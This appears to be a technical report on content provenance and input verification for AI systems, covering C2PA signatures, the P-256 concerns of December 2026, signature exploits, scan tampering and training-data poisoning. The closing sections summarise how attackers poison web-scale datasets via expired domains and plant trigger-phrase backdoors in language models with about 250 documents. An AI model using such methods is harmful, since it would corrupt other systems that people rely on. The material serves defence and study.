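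| A timestamp authority's key | Give pictures false dates | Its tokens, unless other evidence supports them |
| A signature algorithm | All of the above, wherever the algorithm is in use | Every signature made with it, unless a sound timestamp predates the break |

### How a checker learns of a revocation

Revoking a certificate doesn't change the pictures already in circulation. A saved copy still contains the old certificate with its original expiry date, and the signature still matches, so the checker has to get the revocation status from another source.

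An authority can publish a list of revoked certificates for checkers to download, say once a day. It can also run a server that checkers query about individual certificates. If a checker queries camera 417's certificate, the server returns a short signed statement that the certificate was good, or that the authority revoked it on a given date. This response is more current than yesterday's list, but the authority can see which certificates people are checking.

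C2PA's standard also lets the signing program fetch such a statement and attach it to the manifest. If the statement dates from the time of capture, a checker can later see that the authority considered the certificate good then, even if the authority has since closed its server. But the statement can't reveal a key theft that the maker discovers later.

The C2PA standard provides for revoking certificates, but it doesn't ensure that every verifier checks for revocation, as Nikon found when it revoked its certificates in autumn 2025. That September, a columnist guessed in Heise's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* that C2PA probably had no plan for a global recall of certificates.

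An offline checker must rely on the last list of revoked keys it downloaded. Say a border post downloads one on Monday morning and then loses its connection until Friday. If a maker revokes a stolen key on Tuesday, the post will accept that key's forgeries for three days. It could instead reject every picture once its list is more than a day old, but then anyone who can cut the connection could stop it from accepting genuine pictures. An offline camera has a similar problem, because it may keep signing with a revoked certificate that its owner believes is good.

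### Pictures from before the theft

Revoking a camera's key doesn't have to invalidate everything the camera ever signed. Suppose a thief copies the key of a news photographer's camera on 10 May, and the maker discovers the theft on 14 June. If an independent timestamp token from 2 May covers a picture's signature, the picture must be older than the theft, because the thief didn't yet have the key needed to make that signature.

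A forger could make a picture on 1 June and write 2 May in its manifest, but an honest timestamp authority would date the signature's token 1 June. If the forger leaves the token out, a C2PA checker treats the signature as if it were new and rejects it. A token from a clock inside the camera gives less protection, because a thief who got the signing key might also have got the clock's key.

Which signatures the checker accepts depends on the date from which the maker revokes the certificate. If the maker chooses 14 June, when it learned of the theft, the checker will accept forgeries from the previous 35 days. If it chooses 10 May, the photographer's genuine pictures from those 35 days will also become invalid. If the maker can't establish when the theft happened, it has to revoke the certificate from the last date it can show the key was safe, which may be the day the camera left the factory.

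The photographer can reduce the loss by having every picture timestamped promptly. If she waits until the end of each month, a picture from 2 May gets a token from 31 May, and the checker can't tell it from a forgery.

### The warnings of December 2026

Revocation deals with keys that leak one at a time. If somebody finds a fast way to compute private keys from public ones, every camera that uses the algorithm becomes vulnerable at once, because each picture's certificate contains the camera's public key.

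On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm and judged that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

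Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move the same day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). The chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency also saw no immediate threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had published results days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, but the NSA did not change its advice on those standards.

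In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Google announced that from 15 March 2027 it intends Chrome to stop trusting certificate-authority keys that use P-256. P-256 is an elliptic curve used in a large share of today's digital signatures. Chrome will then show a full-page warning to visitors of any site whose certificate depends on one of those authority keys. Sites may keep P-256 keys of their own for now, although Google strongly encourages them to change. The plan covers website certificates and doesn't affect signatures on photographs.

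### Is P-256 broken?

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a whole number k, and the public key is the result of adding a fixed point on the curve to itself k times. Computing the public key takes a fraction of a second. For P-256, k can be almost any number up to about 2²⁵⁶, and the best published general method of finding k from the public key takes roughly the square root of that, or 2¹²⁸ steps, which is more than any computer could finish.

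The main evidence for a hidden weakness is the list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. The examples include EdDSA, a family of signatures that includes the 256-bit scheme Ed25519, and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which are larger relatives of P-256. RSA is not among the examples. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that the attack needs no quantum computer, since the agencies mentioned no progress in building one.

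Ryan Hurst, in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), is less sure what the list means. The agency had already recommended P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so both would probably have appeared in December even if nobody had found a new attack. The cryptographer Adam Back similarly notes that the NSA's approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015.

This explains why P-256 is missing from the approved list, but not why the NSA is more lenient with short RSA keys. The list also omits 2,048-bit RSA, but a footnote allows it where older equipment needs it. NIST has estimated that breaking such a key takes about 2¹¹² steps, compared with about 2¹²⁸ for P-256. P-256 should therefore be about 65,536 times harder to break, so it would seem to deserve the exception more.

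Garrett suggests an innocent explanation. Some old systems may support only 2,048-bit RSA, while the NSA may know of none that can use P-256 but not P-384. But Garrett also notes that most PC security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, which weakens this explanation. It is still possible, because those chips could fall back on RSA.

Chrome's plan suggests the same thing, because the browser will reject P-256 authorities while still accepting those with 2,048-bit RSA keys. But Martin (2026) notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google may just be following the NSA. Martin also reports that Bruce Schneier has heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 is broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than it was designed to be. Schneier doesn't know the details, and nobody has confirmed the account.

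RSA may not be safe either. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, says he received a briefing, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post that appears to tell people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are at risk.

P-256 is probably weaker than cryptographers believed in November, though nobody outside a small group knows by how much. For a camera owner, the cost of an attack matters more than whether P-256 counts as broken. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026), written after Google's announcement, suggests that an attack must be expensive, since Google moved against authorities' keys and left individual sites' keys alone. If breaking one key cost a million dollars, no forger would spend that on a single camera when extracting its key by other means might cost $30,000. An authority's key could be worth the price because it can certify as many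 false cameras as the forger wants.

### Signatures and old photographs

Much of the official urgency concerns secrets, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them decades later. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA, unlike most people, has secrets to keep for 75 years or more. A signature on a photograph keeps nothing secret, so recording it gives an adversary no such advantage.

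Photographs have a different long-term problem. Someone who learns in 2035 how to compute a P-256 private key from its public key could do so with the public key from a 2026 picture, then sign a new picture with a 2026 date. The forgery would have the same certificate as the original, so only evidence of age that doesn't depend on P-256 would distinguish them.

An archive can create that evidence now. A newspaper with 400,000 signed pictures could put them in one hash tree, have an authority that uses a stronger algorithm timestamp the root, and renew the timestamp as needed. It could also publish the root in print, which would preserve evidence of the date even if every current signature algorithm failed, as long as the hash function remained secure. The NSA's examples of algorithms to look for are all for key exchange or signatures, and none is a hash function such as SHA-256.

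### What C2PA permits and what cameras use

Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, from May 2025, permits elliptic-curve signatures on P-256, P-384 and P-521, RSA signatures with keys of at least 2,048 bits, and Ed25519. It includes no post-quantum algorithm. The table compares that list with the NSA's advice, which is for national security systems and doesn't bind camera makers.

| Permitted by C2PA | NSA's position in December 2026 |
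|---|---|
| P-256 | Find and replace |
| P-384, P-521 | Acceptable until post-quantum signatures are available |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | Only where older equipment needs it |
| RSA, 3,072 bits or more | Acceptable until post-quantum signatures are available |
| Ed25519 | Find and replace |

A maker could therefore stop using P-256 without waiting for C2PA to change its standard. Moving to ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature scheme the NSA recommends, would require a version of the standard that permits it and verification software that can read it. Apple's reference images already combine RSA with ML-DSA, but they are outside C2PA.

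Camera makers seldom say which signing algorithms they use. Sony describes its cameras' signatures only as proprietary and C2PA-compliant, so they could use any algorithm in the table. The Pixel 10 very probably uses P-256, because it keeps its keys in Android's most protected type of storage, for which Android's documentation lists P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA as the signing options. Operators can check the signatures they receive, since each C2PA signature includes the name of its algorithm and the certificates show which keys the authorities used. An insurer could take last month's claims and count the affected signatures in an afternoon.

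As of 5 December 2026, neither C2PA nor any maker of conventional cameras appears to have commented publicly on P-256. Three days is too short to read anything into their silence. Apple and Google supported the general move to post-quantum cryptography, but their joint statement with the other companies doesn't settle what happens to signatures on photographs.

### Replacing an algorithm in cameras already sold

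Hurst gives three reasons why the web can change quickly. Each browser maker decides which authorities to trust, so it can set a deadline. Most website certificates last 90 days and renew automatically. Browsers already accept P-384 and RSA. About a quarter of the web's certificates depend on a P-256 authority, but more than 99% of those will expire before Chrome's deadline anyway.

Content credentials share some of these advantages. C2PA can set an end date for an authority on its trust list, and checkers that follow the standard should already accept P-384. The authorities could probably switch to it within months. But an operator who keeps a separate list has to add the new authority and remove the old one. As long as the old one stays on the list, a forger with its key can still issue certificates for cameras that don't exist.

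The cameras themselves will take longer. A firmware update can install a new certificate or signing program, and Nikon added signing to the Z6 III this way a year after the camera went on sale. Whether an update can also change the algorithm depends on the chip that holds the key. If the chip supports only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, the maker can switch to RSA, which signs much more slowly, or move the key into ordinary memory, where it is easier to steal. Garrett would keep a weaker key in hardware as long as breaking the algorithm is harder than breaking into the chip, but can't tell whether it still is.

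The problem is more serious if the camera uses P-256 to check its firmware updates. Someone who computed the maker's update key could sign false firmware, and a camera running that firmware could sign anything. The maker may have built the matching public key permanently into the hardware, in which case no update can replace it.

Post-quantum signatures are also larger. A P-256 signature takes up 64 bytes, a 2,048-bit RSA signature takes up 256, and a signature from ML-DSA-65, a medium-strength version of the new scheme, takes up 3,309. The difference hardly matters for a five-megabyte photograph. But a thermometer that signs a reading every second would produce about 286 megabytes of signatures a day with ML-DSA-65, compared with about 5.5 with P-256. It could sign readings in batches using a hash tree, if the user can wait a little for the proof.

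Official timetables allow several years. A June 2026 order described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) requires US agencies to move their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. The deadline for signatures is 2031. Britain wants the most important work finished by the start of 2031. NIST said on 3 December that a faster schedule for retiring the older algorithms was coming soon.

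US agencies were supposed to sign their internet address records by December 2009, but Hurst reports that NIST still finds unsigned federal domains almost seventeen years later. This gives reason to doubt that newer deadlines will be met. Hurst advises hardware buyers to have the vendor demonstrate how to change the algorithm that a device uses to verify its firmware. If the change requires replacing the circuit board, it is better to find out before buying 200 cameras that may stay in service until 2040.

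## What must an AI system check before it accepts a signed input?

An insurer that receives a signed photograph of a dented car should run seven checks before passing it to its model. Several of these checks can fail for innocent reasons, so the insurer also has to decide in advance which failures lead to rejection and which lead to human review.

| Check, in order | What a failure means |
|---|---|
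| Does the signature match the file? | The file changed after signing, or the record belongs to another file |
| Does the certificate trace back to an approved authority? | Anybody could have made the signature |
| Has the issuer revoked the certificate? | A thief may have the key, or the device may have signed false data |
| Was the certificate in date at signing, and is the picture recent enough? | The evidence has expired, or the picture is old |
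| Does the signature cover everything the model will use? | Someone could have changed the rest without detection |
| Should this device be supplying this picture? | The signature is genuine but comes from the wrong source |
| Is the picture new to the system? | Someone is sending genuine data again |

In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) tells checkers to do part of the time check early, by looking for a valid timestamp before they follow the certificate chain, because an authority may have been on the approved list when the camera signed but not a year later.

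A mismatch in the first check shows that something is wrong, but not that anyone attacked the file. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, tracks signed images on websites. Its page *C2PA content credentials* lists 15 such images in crawls up to July 2026, one of which no longer matched its hash. IPTC says the usual cause of a mismatch is a delivery network that recompresses images to make a site load faster.

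### Results between pass and fail

C2PA's procedure has a third type of result besides success and failure, called informational. The result is informational if a checker skips the online lookup of a certificate's revocation status or gets no answer. An invalid timestamp also produces an informational result, and the checker then ignores the timestamp and tests the certificate against today's date. Software that accepts every picture that has no failure code can therefore accept one signed with a revoked certificate, because the revocation status was never checked. The insurer has to choose a response to each informational code, as it does for each failure.

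C2PA made the lookup optional to protect the privacy of people who check pictures. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that this was a mistake, because none of the standard's guarantees hold if checkers accept stolen keys. It recommends downloadable lists of revoked certificates instead. C2PA doesn't let signing programs use such lists, partly because they can be large and slow to download. That is a reasonable concern for someone checking one picture on a phone, but an insurer could download a list once and use it for a whole day's claims.

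The study also found that approved checking tools give contradictory results. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate behind one of Horshack's AI-generated pictures, Adobe's tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA's conformance programme sets no security requirements for checkers and doesn't examine their code, so an operator should test its tool with files that ought to fail, such as one with a revoked certificate.

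Someone can also replace a photograph's timestamp token, because the token covers the camera's signature but nothing the camera signed refers to the token. An honest authority would give the new token a later date. A photograph the driver took last year, before the dent, could then appear to date from this morning, as long as the camera's certificate was still valid. The researchers suggest putting timestamped evidence inside the signed data, much as Apple's camera mode does.

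Even an unaltered file can fail the time check. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because of expired certificates. This matters for election records, which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months. A valid timestamp from the day of signing should prevent failures caused by expired certificates.

### The lottery ticket with the winning numbers

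On 28 August 2026, Buchanan photographed a lottery ticket a few hours before the EuroMillions draw, and afterwards edited the photo to show the winning numbers. The edited file still has a valid signature and a genuine timestamp from before the draw.

This worked because the signature covered none of the picture. C2PA lets a signer exclude ranges of bytes from the hash, and Buchanan's manifest excluded all 3,995,383 bytes of the file. The hash was therefore computed over no data, which gives the same result for every picture. The signature covered that hash and the timestamp covered the signature, so both remained valid however he changed the ticket. When he published the result on 2 October, none of the verification tools he could find flagged anything unusual.

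C2PA can't abolish exclusions, because the hash has to leave out at least the manifest. Some formats need more exclusions. PNG files, for example, contain a checksum for each block of data, and inserting the signature changes the checksum of the block that holds it. If the signature also covered that checksum, each would depend on the other.

An honest signer can also create a risk by leaving data out of the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out a photograph's GPS data, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* shows a signed picture whose location the researchers changed. ProofMode's checking tool didn't detect the change and displayed the false location.

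Version 2.3 of the standard requires a checker to reject a file if the excluded range that holds the manifest contains anything besides the manifest and padding. Buchanan's range also contained the photograph, so the tools should have rejected the lottery ticket, but they apparently didn't enforce the rule. For exclusions elsewhere in the file, the standard requires only an informational code. Google's (2026) open-source checker records that code and goes on to compare the hashes.

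Buchanan considers it trivial to reject files that exclude everything. A small exclusion is harder to judge because it may be harmless or may let someone change the picture's whole appearance. He proposes that C2PA specify exactly which parts of each file format a signer may exclude and require checkers to enforce those limits. This seems right, since the legitimate reasons for exclusions are few and depend on the format.

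Neal Krawetz criticised large exclusions in June 2025 and later worked on *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which recommends protecting the entire file. C2PA adopted some of the paper's suggestions in version 2.3, but the researchers say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the lottery ticket.

An operator who controls the cameras can act without waiting for a new version. The factory with 200 identical inspection cameras knows what their files look like, so it can reject any file that excludes more than those cameras normally do.

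### Is it the right device, and is the data new?

A trusted certificate may belong to an image generator. OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images that IPTC found, and 13 of the 15 passed IPTC's checks. An insurer that took any trusted signature as proof that an image was a photograph would have accepted at least four of OpenAI's images. The insurer has to require a camera's certificate and read the manifest's list of actions to see how the image was created.

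How precisely an operator can identify the device depends on how much the maker protects the device owner's privacy. The factory can require that every picture of station 12 come from the camera at station 12. With a customer's Pixel 10 or iPhone, the insurer can confirm only the type of phone that took a picture, because both phones hide which individual device took it.

Someone could record an hour of signed video from an empty corridor, play it to the security system during a burglary the next night, and pass all the checks so far. Rejecting frames more than a few seconds old would stop this. C2PA's rules for live video also number the segments, and the checker reports a failure if a number is wrong or, where segments refer to the previous one, if that reference doesn't match. An operator who owns the cameras can also send each one a new random number to include in the signed data, since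 an old recording can't contain that number.

Still pictures may arrive days after capture, so the insurer needs a list of the ones it has already received. It should store the hash that the camera signed, not a hash of the whole file, because anyone can change the bytes the signature doesn't cover and make an old file look new. At 32 bytes per hash, even a camera recording 30 frames a second would add only about 83 megabytes a day.

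### Why resizing breaks a signature

Most image models work with smaller images than cameras produce, so a program has to shrink a photograph before the model can use it. If the photograph measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and the model expects 224 by 224, the program reduces 12 million pixels to 50,176. The camera's signature does not cover the resized image.

Cropping and JPEG compression also change the data that the camera signed. Even lossless compression, which keeps every pixel, stores the picture as different bytes, so the hash won't match until someone restores the original file. A hash check can't distinguish any of these changes from someone editing a dent into the photo of the car.

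### Check first, then process

The simplest solution is to check the original file before changing it. One program verifies the signature, keeps the verified copy in memory, resizes that copy and passes it to the model. It must not read the file from the disk again after the check, because someone could have replaced it.

This protects the picture only if nobody has tampered with the program. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, can keep out even the computer's administrator. It can also sign a statement that a particular program produced a particular output from a given input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that should stop at stop signs. The signed statement could show that the decision to stop came from the right program and the camera's actual data.

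Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the isolation slowed most typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 processors by less than 7%. Most of the delay came from moving data between processors, so a system that handles large pictures might slow down more.

### Sign every stage

If several companies handle a picture, each company's software can check the version it receives and sign the version it passes on. Signing is fast. In benchmarks of an open-source C2PA library on CodSpeed (2025), signing a 100-kilobyte file took about 5 to 20 milliseconds, depending on the format. But the factory's 200 cameras might produce 6,000 frames a second, and at 7 milliseconds per frame, signing them would need 42 processor cores at every stage. Signing frames in batches with a hash tree would reduce the number of cores considerably.

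As with the photograph of the flooded street, the receiver has to trust every program in the series. C2PA allows a program to check earlier manifests faster by relying on the validation results that the previous program recorded. One compromised program can then record that a picture passed a check when it did not. Signatures at each stage would at least show investigators which company's program recorded the false result.

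### Prove the edit

A receiver who doesn't want to trust those programs could ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the picture was made from a signed original using only permitted edits. VerITAS, a system by Datta, Chen and Boneh (2024), was the first to produce such proofs for photographs of about 30 megapixels. With a signer as weak as a camera, producing the proof for one 90-megabyte image took just over 13 minutes and cost about $0.54 in rented computing. With a more powerful signer, it took just over three minutes and cost $0.13. Checking the proof took less than a second in both cases.

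At the higher price, proofs for an insurer's 100,000 pictures would cost $54,000 and take one machine about two and a half years. The insurer can avoid the expense by asking for the originals. A newspaper has a better reason to pay, since it could show that a cropped photograph is genuine without revealing the woman it cropped out. Thirteen minutes per frame is far too slow for a live camera, so of these methods, only checking first suits most AI systems without much extra work.

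### What to do with unsigned inputs

Only 15 (0.22%) of the 6,845 images that IPTC examined had a manifest. The websites with signed images included news outlets in Kazakhstan, Japan and Nepal. At that rate, a developer would have to look through about 456,000 images from similar sites to find 1,000 signed ones.

If an AI system accepts unsigned pictures on the same terms as signed ones, its checks are pointless, because a forger can delete the manifest. But honest people lose manifests too, because screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

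The operator therefore needs to know from some other source whether a picture should have been signed. Web browsers solved a similar problem by remembering which sites require encryption and refusing unencrypted connections to them. The factory can likewise refuse unsigned frames. All of its cameras sign their frames, so an unsigned one means a camera has failed or somebody has interfered.

The insurer has a harder problem because its customers own all kinds of phones. A customer with a Pixel 10 who wants to submit a fake can claim to have an older phone. The insurer can still give signed pictures an advantage. It might automatically pay claims of up to $5,000 if the pictures pass every check and up to $500 if they are unsigned, and have a person review the rest. Deleting the manifest would then lower the amount a forger could get without review. But honest customers with old phones would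 wait longer for large payments.

An invisible watermark can help a checker recover a lost manifest, but it is also useful when the manifest is present. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a validly signed manifest can contradict the watermark in the same file. For example, the manifest might describe a photograph while the watermark comes from an image generator. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that such a disagreement gives the insurer a good reason to investigate.

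### How often platforms keep the record

Pictures and videos from social media have usually lost their credentials. In the 2025 *Washington Post* test, all eight platforms removed the credentials from the AI-generated video, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, technicians at the Content Authenticity Initiative acknowledge that platforms commonly delete or damage such data when processing uploads.

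One video is a small test, but a larger audit had similar results. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms commonly removed the provenance signals after upload. They labelled 61% of the files that carried standard signals, which shows that a platform can use a record and still delete it.

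Other audits have counted only the labels. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. In a 2026 test, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of Indicator's posts, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. An operator can't work out from these figures how many files kept their credentials.

All of these tests used AI-generated files. Camera signatures probably survive no better, since a photo that a platform has compressed no longer matches its signed hash, even if the platform keeps the manifest. California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data, which takes effect in January 2027, may help. Until then, the insurer should ask customers for the original file and make sure that its own upload page doesn't compress the photo before the check.

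### False cancers in hospital scans

Hospitals have an advantage over the insurer because they own the machines that make their images. They might want to use it because attackers can tamper with scans. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to add convincing signs of lung cancer to three-dimensional CT scans, or to remove real ones.

Three radiologists first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that researchers had altered 60 of them, adding cancer to 30 and removing it from 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans where it had been added and found none in 94% of the scans where it had been removed. An AI screening program misdiagnosed every altered scan it received.

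The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still accepted 60% of the added cancers as real and missed 87% of the removed ones. Each percentage comes from only 15 judgments, with three people each reading five scans, so neither is precise. But the results give little reason to hope that a warning alone would protect patients.

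With a hospital's permission, the team also intercepted and altered scans on the hospital's internal network. If the scanner had signed each scan and the receiving software had required a valid signature, the software would have rejected the altered scans, however convincing they looked. Encrypting the connection would also have stopped this interception, but it wouldn't protect scans already in the archive.

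A signature from the scanner wouldn't stop every false diagnosis. A CT scanner's computer calculates the images from X-ray measurements, so an intruder on that computer could alter the images before the scanner signs them. Somebody could also put one patient's genuine scan in another patient's record. To catch that, the signature has to cover the patient's identity as well as the pixels, and the AI software has to check that the signed identity matches the patient it was asked to assess.

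A medical scan often consists of hundreds of separate files, one for each slice. If the scanner signs only the individual slices, someone can delete the three that show a tumour, and every remaining signature will still be valid. C2PA's guidance for AI systems suggests a single top-level record that lists all the files in an input, so that the checker can see that three are missing.

A medical scan of 300 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels with two bytes per pixel, contains about 157 megabytes, which a computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second can process in a third of a second. Legitimate changes to the file are a bigger problem than speed. Hospitals correct misspelled names, remove names for research and compress old scans to save space, and each of these changes can break a signature over the whole file.

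DICOM, the standard format for medical images, partly solves this problem by letting a signature cover only selected fields. If the signature covers the pixels but not the name, a clerk can correct the name and the pixels stay protected. But an intruder can change the name too, which is the same weakness that C2PA's exclusions have. It would be safer to sign the name as well and have the clerk's software sign a record of the correction.

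DICOM has supported digital signatures since the early 2000s, but hospitals rarely used them when *CT-GAN* appeared. There seems to be no recent survey of how many scanners sign their images, so a developer of medical AI should ask each hospital and expect most scans to be unsigned. A hospital that can't replace its scanners could put a small computer beside each one to sign the scans as they leave. This would protect the scans between that computer and the AI software, but not on the short cable between the scanner and the computer.

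## Does provenance stop the poisoning of training data?

Suppose a group of garages labels 100,000 photographs from past claims as "minor" or "severe", and the insurer trains a damage-assessment model on them. If an intruder later changes some labels in the insurer's database, a hash or signature from the day the labels arrived will reveal the change. But if a dishonest garage labels minor dents as severe, its labels will still match their hashes and carry its valid signature, because they were already wrong when they were hashed and signed.

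Provenance therefore works well against the intruder and does little to stop the garage. It may still help the insurer find the garage afterwards.

### How to commit to a dataset

A commitment is a short value that fixes the contents of a dataset, so that nobody can change the data later without detection. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, Microsoft Research, 2021) describes VAMP, an early design for using signed commitments in machine learning. VAMP was adapted from a system for authenticating news media.

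1. The dataset's creator hashes the data and the labels, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. If adding the manifest to the dataset would break existing training programs, the creator stores it in a separate file or online.
2. A public ledger records the manifest, which preserves the order in which people published datasets and models.
3. Before training, the developer verifies the signature, hashes the data again and compares the results. The developer checks the training software in the same way.
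4. After training, the developer signs a manifest for the model, with pointers back to the manifests of the data behind it.

Models usually learn from small groups of examples called minibatches, and a developer may want to check each group as it loads. Hashes of groups of 64 examples can't be used to check groups of 128, so under VAMP, the dataset creator must compute a set of hashes for every size the developer might choose. The VAMP paper describes a design and reports no tests against attacks.

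Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, avoids the minibatch problem by giving each example its own place in a hash tree. For a collection of sound recordings, the entry for example i is

ℓᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ aᵢ ‖ fᵢ),

where id is the example's identifier, y is its label, a is the hash of the recording, f is the hash of the processed version that the model learns from, and ‖ means "joined to". Changing one label changes the root, which the developer has signed. The label has to be part of the entry because an attacker may never touch the recording.

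### Forty-eight mislabelled trucks

Dahme tested how much damage a few false labels can do to a model that identifies vehicles by sound. The data consisted of about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. After Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, the model mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, averaged over three training runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before.

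Overall accuracy barely reflects the failure because trucks make up only 2.7% of the recordings. If a class makes up a fraction β of the test data, getting every example of it wrong lowers accuracy by at most β, so here the drop can't exceed 2.7 percentage points. Ordinary variation between training runs can hide a drop of that size. Similarly, a model could miss every case of a rare disease in a collection of scans with little effect on its overall accuracy.

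Dahme had relabelled 48 of only about 182 trucks in the training set, which is more than a quarter of them, so the number is less alarming than it looks.

When Dahme gave the checking program a list with altered labels, the root didn't match and the program stopped before training, so the commitment detects labels changed after signing. But the program builds the tree only after it has processed the recordings, so it commits to any labels that were already wrong. Dahme lists a compromised labelling company as a possible attacker, and this defense wouldn't catch one that delivered false labels at the start.

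Dahme goes too far in concluding that cryptographic checks of this kind are the only reliable defense against these attacks. Dahme's own comparison of defenses also lists measuring accuracy separately for each class as a way to detect the false truck labels. The insurer could measure its model's accuracy on minor dents alone, using test pictures labelled by its own staff, and this might expose the dishonest garage.

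### Web images that change after indexing

Many large image datasets list web addresses and captions instead of including the images, because distributing copies would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the dataset's maintainer compiled the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker can exploit this delay by taking over listed addresses and replacing the images there.

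Anyone can buy a web address after its owner stops paying for the domain name. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. In a simulation on their own computers, they altered 1,000 images from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, and models trained on the altered data misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

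They also bought a few domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without supplying any altered images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. When they searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack, they found none.

The maintainer of an image dataset can publish a SHA-256 hash of each image alongside its address, so that developers can discard any image that doesn't match. This completely stops attackers from poisoning the dataset by replacing images, if the maintainer hashed each image before anyone altered it. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. A maintainer should therefore hash each image when collecting it, rather than when publishing the list.

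However, hashes also reject harmless changes. The researchers compared the original images from Conceptual Captions, a dataset released in 2018, with what was online in 2023.

| Images in Conceptual Captions | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Online and matching the original hash | 1.1 million |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million |

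A strict check would throw away 62% of the images that were still available. Most of these had presumably changed for harmless reasons, since websites often resize, crop or recompress their pictures. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when a picture looks the same, would keep more of them. But Carlini and colleagues reject it as a defense because an attacker can make a poisoned image whose hash matches the original's.

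After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets published image hashes. Three large datasets released later in 2023 had none. LAION had earlier published hashes for one collection, but they covered the text of each image's web address and caption, not the image itself.

Published hashes also help only if developers check them. Two older face collections did include image hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each collection could verify them. They added a checking option to the program used for most of the downloads they had logged.

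### Bad data with an accurate record

Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use periodic snapshots of the site. If someone makes a malicious edit just before a snapshot, the edit stays in the snapshot even after editors remove it from the live page. Everyone who downloads the snapshot gets the same file with the same correct hash, so checking the hash doesn't reveal the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, although they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

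"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests holding back each Wikipedia snapshot and applying corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. It estimates that editors would reverse 90% of malicious edits with a wait of one day, compared with 50% with a wait of five minutes. Wikipedia's edit history, a detailed provenance record, makes these corrections possible, but the protection comes from people who recognise bad edits.

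A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

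For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the other documents were about as long, the whole set would contain roughly 155 million. If a developer could trace 99.9% of these to trusted sources, the remaining 0.1% would still be 155,000 documents, which could easily include all 250 poisoned ones. A provenance rule therefore has to cover nearly every document, or the developer has to drop the ones it doesn't cover.

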